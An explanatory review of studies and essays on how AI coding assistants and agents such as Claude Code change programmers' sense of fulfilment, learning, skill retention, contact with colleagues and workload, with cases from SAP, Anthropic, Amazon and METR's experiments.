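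Brandebusemeyer and colleagues asked 22 programmers at SAP whether they agreed with the statement "AI makes me feel more fulfilled in my work". Ten disagreed, more than for any other statement about AI. Disagreeing doesn't necessarily mean that AI made their work less fulfilling, since a programmer whose work was just as fulfilling as before should also disagree. The participants answered before the study began, so their answers reflect their earlier experience with AI, not the four days that followed.

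The programmers were divided, although their average answer was 2.91, just below the neutral score of 3. Ten of them scored 2 or lower, so the other 12 must have averaged at least 3.67. At least four of those 12, and probably about eight, therefore agreed that their work was more fulfilling.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating parts of the job that programmers enjoy, such as hands-on coding. This fits the task preferences at Microsoft, but the SAP study did not test it. Its participants mildly agreed that AI is supportive even during enjoyable tasks (3.6), which suggests that at least some of them don't feel that AI takes away their enjoyment.

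Interview findings are similarly mixed. *AI in the Workplace* (2026) includes interviews with eight IT workers, all of whom found their jobs meaningful. Six expected this to last because people would use AI as a tool to work more efficiently. For *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), researchers asked programmers to recall a time when they felt real joy in programming. The paper also reports the view that more gets done with AI but that something real has gone away. An employer who tracks only finished work would miss this loss.

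### Makers and finishers

A popular explanation for such divided answers is that some programmers, the makers, love writing code, while others, the finishers, love having a product that works. On this view, AI gives finishers more working products but takes away the coding that makers love. An essay by Stack Overflow (2026), a company that runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, calls the two groups artisans and builders, respectively, and compares making a chair by hand to assembling hundreds of IKEA chairs in the same time.

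*The Programmer Identity Crisis* (Højberg, 2025) describes the loss from a maker's perspective. Højberg misses deep engagement with code, such as solving puzzles in the far corners of a program, and dislikes switching his attention between several AI agents. Makers are intrinsically motivated by coding itself. Finishers get their reward from the result, and AI may even increase what Hackman and Oldham call task identity, because one person can now complete a whole product that used to take a team.

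To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask programmers whether they value the result or the activity more, and compare how AI affects each group's satisfaction. None of these surveys did so. The closest evidence comes from *AI Where It Matters*, which measured separately how much a task matters to the outcome and how well it fits the programmer's interests. Core tasks such as coding and design scored high on both. If half of the programmers had cared only about the result and half only about the activity, both averages would have been middling.

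This counts against a sharp division, though not decisively. A programmer can rate coding as important to the project without caring much about the product. The survey also compared tasks rather than types of people, so it could have missed a small group of pure makers who are very unhappy with AI.

The essays often describe both motives in one person. In a personal essay published by Significa (2026), a programmer writes that "the loss of coding and the excitement of building come hand in hand". The writer remembers spending three days on a single bug at college, which was no fun at the time but demanded a kind of concentration that now seems precious. One of Afroz and colleagues' respondents said they could "move mountains of work" with AI but were also losing "passion for the craft".

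The data therefore support the idea that programmers value both the making and the result, but only essays support dividing them into two groups, makers and finishers. If those groups existed, an employer could let the makers code by hand and give the finishers as much AI as they liked. But every programmer may need some work that she does herself if most people want some of each.

*You Shall Not Pass!* suggests that the source of a programmer's pride also matters. Pride in the standard of judgement that the job demands is less vulnerable than pride in doing what AI can't do yet, because the amount of such work shrinks with each new model. Programmers who enjoy making things could adapt by caring more about judgement, but it is unclear how easily people can change what they enjoy.

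Some complaints that seem to be about losing the pleasure of making software may be about management. Programmers who spoke to LeadDev, a trade publication, objected to managers requiring AI tools and measuring how much people used them, not to the tools themselves. In *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, Haldar relays accounts from Amazon engineers who felt like "bystanders in their own jobs", but they also said that the company had raised its output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. They might have felt much the same about tighter deadlines without AI.

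Stack Overflow's summary of its 2025 survey recommends letting programmers choose their projects, tools and working hours as far as possible. A rule that everyone must use AI reduces that autonomy for makers and finishers alike, even those who would have chosen to use it anyway.

### Contact with colleagues

Programmers disagree about whether AI will leave them more isolated. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Forty-one percent agreed that greater use of AI would isolate employees, and 37 percent disagreed. In a sample this small, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The question was about the future, so the answers show what respondents expect, not what they have experienced.

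In *At What Cost?*, a position paper without new data, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) argue that programmers who ask AI for help with a bug have fewer reasons to talk to one another, so AI could make programming "faster, but lonelier". They think the effect could be worst for junior programmers, who learn much of the job by asking questions.

The SAP study offers some evidence for the first step in this argument. Participants tended to agree that they turn to AI for feedback more quickly than to their teammates. But in a questionnaire before the study they tended to disagree that AI's feedback was more helpful, and in their daily reports they were undecided. Asking a colleague takes more effort and may interrupt them, so people may use AI even when they would trust the colleague's answer more.

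Afroz and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of both frequent and infrequent users reported no change in the number of meetings they attended or the time they spent in them. This is compatible with the SAP result, because AI is most likely to replace quick questions to the person at the next desk, which don't count as meetings.

When colleagues ask fewer quick questions, the programmer who would have answered gets more time to concentrate but loses a chance to help someone. Martela and Riekki found that helping others is closely tied to meaningful work. The Microsoft programmers' wish to limit AI in mentoring suggests that many want to keep this part of the job.

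AI can also strain the remaining contact between colleagues. One of Afroz and colleagues' respondents resented reviewing a colleague's document and was sure that the review had taken longer than the writing. A participant in Vella and Blincoe's study trusted colleagues who relied heavily on AI "much less" to know what their own code did. These are individual comments, and nobody has measured how common such feelings are. But they suggest that relatedness would suffer even if people talked to each other as often as before.

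### Fear for jobs and changing tools

Fear of losing a job can look like a loss of meaning in the work. In *AI in the Workplace*, two of the eight IT workers doubted that their work would still be worthwhile in future. Their reason was that AI could take it over, and they did not complain that it had made their tasks dull. In Norway, Schwabe and Castellacci found that fear of being replaced by machines was enough to lower job satisfaction.

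Many programmers worry about AI, though more about the profession than about their own jobs. In Giray and colleagues' survey, 54 percent expected the job market for software professionals to shrink within five years, but only 21 percent expected AI to replace their own role, while 79 percent thought it would redefine the role instead. The SAP programmers' main worries included that their jobs would be automated and their skills would decline. One programmer interviewed for the ACM Queue article had taken up AI under pressure, explaining that "either you have to embrace the AI, or you get out of your career".

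These fears could bias the results in either direction. A frightened programmer may feel that her craft no longer matters even if she still enjoys her daily work. She may also praise AI to avoid seeming out of date. Comparing frequent and infrequent AI users who feel equally secure would help separate the effects of AI use from those of fear, and Afroz and colleagues' questionnaire includes the questions needed for this comparison.

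The people who answer such surveys are also a selected group. About 8 percent of the programmers Kumar and colleagues invited completed their survey. *AI Where It Matters* had a response rate of about 15 percent and then excluded anyone with no experience of AI. Afroz and colleagues recruited open-source contributors, who may be unusually fond of coding, since many do such work unpaid. People with strong views for or against AI may have been more willing to take part in any of these studies.

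Self-reports are a problem mainly for measuring productivity. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. A programmer can't be wrong in the same way about whether she enjoyed her day, but she can be wrong about why, and most of these surveys ask people how AI has changed their work. They have to imagine the same job without AI, which becomes harder the longer they use it.

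Many participants also changed tools between Vella and Blincoe's two questionnaires. Of those who answered both, 82 percent changed the combination of AI tools they used, and the average number per person rose from about two to three. Across all respondents, the share using Cursor, a program for writing code with AI built in, rose from 16 to 29 percent. A programmer might have had ChatGPT in mind in October and Cursor in April, and so have described two different ways of working. The drop in concentration could therefore come from the new tools, from the novelty wearing off or from more switching between tools.

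## Programmers who hand coding to AI agents

Most of the surveys of programmers were about coding assistants, which suggest or write code while the programmer works on it. A coding agent carries out a whole task by itself. It reads the existing program, edits files, runs tests and tries again when something fails. The programmer mainly decides what to build and reviews the result, which raises the question of which skills she still uses and whether she still enjoys the work.

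The change has gone very far at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude wrote less than a tenth of the code added to the company's software when Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80 percent in May 2026. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

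The prospectus also reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Montoro (2026) notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes. That share matters for the engineers' experience because someone who rewrites half of Claude's code has a different job from someone who approves it at a glance. Anthropic also had an interest in reporting impressive figures, since it sells Claude to programmers and was about to sell shares to investors.

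Anthropic's engineers probably hand far more of their coding to AI agents than most programmers do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code accounted for about 4 percent of changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That estimate leaves out other companies' agents and is now ten months old.

### Specify, delegate, review, correct

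Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to download their old invoices. The programmer first writes down who may see which invoices, what the file should look like, what should happen if the shop has since corrected an invoice, and which parts of the program the agent must leave alone. She learned much of this at the company, and the agent lacks this knowledge. If explaining it takes longer than writing the code, she may do the task herself.

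Programmers who use AI agents also have to decide which tasks to delegate. Anthropic (2025) studied these choices among its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code. The staff tended to delegate tasks that were self-contained, easy to check, unimportant or boring. They kept the overall design and anything they said required "taste".

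This division was already shifting. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code records that involved designing or planning code rose from 1 to 10 percent, and the share that involved building new features from 14 to 37 percent. These are shares of Claude's work, so they don't show how much designing the engineers still did. But building new features is the work that programmers in an earlier survey enjoyed most and were least likely to hand over.

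While the agent works, the programmer can wait or start something else. In records from August 2025, Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input averaged 21, about twice as many as six months earlier. Some engineers always had several copies running. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described running five at once and moving between them to give instructions and check results.

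Programmers complain most about reviewing code. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger who likes AI tools, was passing on other programmers' objections when he told The New York Times that "it's more fun to write code than to read code" and that reading becomes most of the job with these tools. He added on his blog that it had taken him about 15 years to get over his own dislike of reading other people's code. One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70 percent of their work was now reviewing and revising.

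Code review must also have changed since then. A hypothetical engineer who wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 45 times as many would have 4,500 lines to check. At 300 lines an hour, reading them all carefully would take her 15 hours a day. She would therefore have to rely on automatic tests, read only the riskiest parts or let AI do some of the reviewing. Montoro reports that Claude already helps to review code at Anthropic.

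If the result is wrong, the programmer explains the problem to the agent or fixes the code herself. Human messages per Claude Code record fell from an average of 6.2 to 4.1 in the six months to August 2025, so either the agent needed less correction or people had become better at instructing it. But some employees spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, because they had to understand and clean up code they had not written.

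AI agents take over dull work, but also work that programmers might enjoy. Anthropic's staff used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, and estimated that 44 percent of the work they did with it consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. Multiplying these averages suggests that they used Claude for unpleasant tasks in about 26 percent of their work, and for tasks they might have enjoyed or not minded in another 33 percent. They would never have done 27 percent of the Claude-assisted work without Claude, so not all of it was work they lost.

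### Pride and company at Anthropic

The engineers disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One, who had programmed for 25 years, said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling" and preferred to put on music and concentrate on building something. A third missed that concentration but gladly gave it up to get more done.

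One engineer had expected to feel bored or scared by now but was excited instead. They had always believed that they enjoyed writing code, but found that they enjoyed what the code let them do. If other programmers are also wrong about what they enjoy, surveys that ask them to predict how they would feel about using agents will be unreliable.

Claude also changed how the staff worked together. One employee asked more questions than before but put 80 to 90 percent of them to Claude. About half of those interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as ever, while others had less contact. Some were glad not to take up a colleague's time, but others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but admitted that they got better answers and learned faster.

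Anthropic acknowledges that its employees did not answer anonymously and may have made Claude's effects sound better than they were, so their complaints are more believable than their praise. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. The study is therefore better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is. It also dates from when most staff could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

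### An experiment on learning

Programmers constantly have to learn new tools, and much of that learning happens while they struggle with a task. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens to this learning when AI can do the task. Tamkin is an Anthropic employee and Shen has ties to the company through its fellowship programme, so the unfavourable result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest.

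The researchers recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional programmers, who used the programming language Python at least once a week. More than half had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. The researchers gave them 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could.

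Everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77 percent of those with it. The gap appeared at every level of experience and was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an agent's work.

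The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes dealing with the assistant. But everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix errors themselves. The typical person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to learn how it works to fix them.

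The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
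| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent. So some people who used AI still learned. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or keener learners anyway.

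Seven of the twelve successful learners did not ask the assistant for code, so their results are also a poor guide to working with agents. Only the other five had it write code and still learned well. It is plausible that programmers can hand over the coding and keep learning by asking for explanations, but in this experiment the evidence for that comes from those five people.

Both groups said they had enjoyed the task. The AI group found it easier, while the group without AI felt they had learned more. Some AI users wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding, and wished they had paid more attention. A survey of enjoyment alone would not have shown the difference in learning.

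Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, since an agent's user has less to think about, but they did not test this. Their participants spent an hour with Trio, a library unfamiliar to them, which is very different from years in a job. The participants also had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, while an employee who needs it every week may go back and learn it properly.

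The result seems to conflict with the study of customer support agents, in which beginners kept working faster when their AI assistant failed. One likely reason is that the support agents still ran every conversation themselves and had to read a suggestion before sending it, while the programmers who learned least could paste in a solution without understanding it.

### Skills that fade

Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured whether programmers learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills through lack of practice. Some of Anthropic's engineers believed they were losing skills this way. One could immediately recall how to use tools they had explored by hand, but had to ask AI about newer ones. Another missed what they used to learn while tracking down a difficult error, when they read a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant to the error but showed how the whole system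 worked.

Others were relaxed about it. One was certain their skills were fading but thought "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. Some occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it.

None of this shows how much skill anyone has lost. Programmers notice when they can't remember a command, but those who become worse at spotting errors in review may never find out about the ones they missed. Researchers could measure the loss by testing programmers without AI before they start using agents and again a year later, and comparing them with programmers who kept coding by hand.

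Losing coding skills would matter even if nobody wrote code by hand again. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose them by relying on Claude. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like a talented beginner's idea, and that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

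### Whether directing agents is deskilled work

In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, applies Braverman's argument about deskilling to programming. Responding to Cherny's account of running five agents at once, he argues that "wrangling agents requires much less skill than producing elegant code from scratch". Employers can more easily control and replace people whose work takes less skill, so he expects fewer and worse-paid programming jobs. He also expects less stable software and slower innovation, with technology companies as the only clear winners.

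Newport accepts that AI tools can help programmers, but he objects to treating a job that consists of assigning work to agents as the natural next step. He points out that Cherny has reason to be enthusiastic, since he leads a team at Anthropic and probably owns stock options. Newport has a position to defend too. He wrote *Deep Work*, which praises long, undistracted concentration, and that is hard to achieve while switching between five agents.

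Several readers disagreed in the comments on his essay. One argued that anyone who thinks specifying software rigorously is easy should try it for a couple of days, and that employers will pay well for the judgement it takes. Another compared agents to earlier programming languages, saying that programmers once wrote instructions close to machine code and that few people would call someone deskilled for using Python instead. A third replied that a programmer using a new language still has to do the thinking that an agent would do for her.

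The evidence so far counts against Newport's claim that directing agents takes much less skill. The security engineer needed a lot of experience to reject Claude's dangerous solution. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who let AI write all the code finished quickly but understood little of it, so they would have been poor judges of it.

The same experiment supports Newport's worry about the longer term. A senior engineer at Anthropic could recognise a good answer only because they had learned to program "the hard way", and thought a beginner would now need deliberate effort to keep improving. Directing agents may be highly skilled work for people who learned to code without them, but it may become less skilled as those people retire.

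The comparison with programming languages is weaker than it looks. Python translates a program by fixed rules, so a programmer almost never has to check the translation. An agent works from a description in ordinary English, which it can interpret in several ways, so someone has to check whether it chose the right interpretation. If agents become so reliable that nobody needs to check, the comparison will fit better, but the programmer will also lose much of the judgement that was supposed to be her higher skill.

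Some employers may also keep people in charge for safety reasons. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build new generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. This would preserve some demand for human judgement, though an online shop may see less need for such oversight.

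Specification may also be more or less fulfilling than review, even if both take skill. The programmers surveyed at Microsoft wanted more time to design new systems, so they might welcome a job that involves more specification. If Willison is right about how programmers feel about review, a job that consists mostly of reading an agent's code would suit far fewer of them.

### Shorter deadlines at Amazon

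Anthropic's engineers said they chose which tasks to give to Claude. In a May 2025 New York Times article by Noam Scheiber, Amazon engineers described having much less choice, and some compared their jobs to warehouse work.

Scheiber writes that when new technology came to car making, meatpacking and secretarial work, employers typically broke jobs into simpler tasks that workers repeated at high speed, rather than cutting jobs. Picciano (2025) reproduces the passage in *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* New Savanna's *What happens to programming jobs when AI writes more and more code?* (2025) quotes Scheiber's claim that some software engineers now find their work more routine, less thoughtful and much faster paced.

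One Amazon engineer said that he used to have a few weeks to build a website feature and now often had a few days. In an article quoted in jsr6720's *John Henry and the Steam Engine*, he explains that he can manage this only by using AI and holding fewer of the meetings where he used to get feedback from colleagues and explore other ideas. Part of the extra speed therefore comes from giving up conversations that probably made the work more sociable and interesting.

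Three Amazon engineers told the newspaper that managers had increasingly pushed them to use AI. People who agree to talk to a reporter about their employer are often unhappy with it, and three engineers are too few to represent all of Amazon's programmers. Others in the article welcome the change.

Managers' interests differ from programmers'. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, credited AI with saving the equivalent of 4,500 years of programmers' work. That figure doesn't show whether programmers got any of the time back. Amazon also sells AI services, so it benefits when people believe they work well. Some managers argue that AI frees engineers from tedious tasks for more interesting ones.

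In Anthropic's survey, employees said they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task and produced much more, so most of the benefit went into extra output. The survey could not show whether they used the time they saved for other tasks, checking Claude's work or leaving earlier.

Whether programmers gain or lose time depends on how far managers shorten the deadlines. Say a feature used to take 15 days and takes six with an agent. If the manager allows eight days, the programmer has time to think about the design or help a colleague. If the manager allows four, the programmer has to work longer days, work faster or do the job less carefully. The Amazon engineers' accounts are evidence of shorter deadlines and a faster pace, but they don't show how many more hours anyone worked.

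Running several agents could make a working day more intense even without a deadline. A programmer who waited for one agent would get a break, but if she fills the wait with a second task, as one of Vella and Blincoe's respondents did, she has to remember both tasks and keep switching between them.

Employers can also pressure programmers to use AI by measuring how much they use it. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told its staff that AI use was a "baseline expectation" and would count in performance reviews. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon had a leaderboard of AI use but has dropped it, and that Uber spent its AI budget in four months. Pressure from employers makes high usage weak evidence that programmers like the tools, because some may be using them to satisfy their managers.

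### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR's experiments are better evidence of what programmers prefer, because the participants worked on their own open-source projects and no employer told them to use AI. METR paid experienced programmers to submit tasks they planned to do anyway, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

METR ran the first experiment in early 2025, with 16 programmers according to Fortune. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. By then agents such as Claude Code had become common, and METR had trouble finding people who would agree to do half their work without AI.

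Some programmers declined to take part for that reason. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had not allowed AI.

This made the speed results unreliable. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the experiment was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most.

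The Next Web's headline that programmers "won't work without AI anymore" is an overstatement. METR believes the problem affected a minority of programmers and tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Still, turning down paid work is stronger evidence of a preference than a survey answer.

This preference is partly for speed. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Almost anyone would choose the two hours, even if they found the work less interesting, because that frees the other 18. But some programmers also enjoyed the tools. One who had taken part in the first experiment was torn about joining the second, explaining that "I really like using AI!"

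Another participant compared going back to coding by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The distance hasn't changed, but the walk feels longer. The meal company's support agents and Wu and colleagues' participants reacted similarly. Programmers may therefore refuse to work without AI partly because using it has made coding by hand less enjoyable.

A programmer can also prefer working with an agent but find her job less fulfilling than it was before agents arrived. Suppose she would have rated her job at 5.5 out of 7 back then. Her company then buys agents and shortens every deadline. She would now rate the job at 4.5 with an agent and at 3 without one, since she could never meet the new deadlines by hand. She would refuse to give up the agent, and an experiment like METR's would correctly record that she prefers working with it, even though her rating has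 fallen by a point.

She would answer differently if asked whether she wanted the old job back, with its old deadlines, but no programmer can choose that alone. One of Newport's readers made a similar point about competition. Using agents gives each programmer an advantage over her peers, so all of them may end up using agents even if most would have preferred that nobody did.

METR is considering an experiment in which each programmer uses AI for all of her tasks or for none. If it ran for several months and included regular questions about satisfaction and meaning, it could show whether working with agents is more fulfilling once people are used to it. Volunteers would be hard to find, since a programmer who won't give up AI for half of her tasks is even less likely to give it up for all of them.
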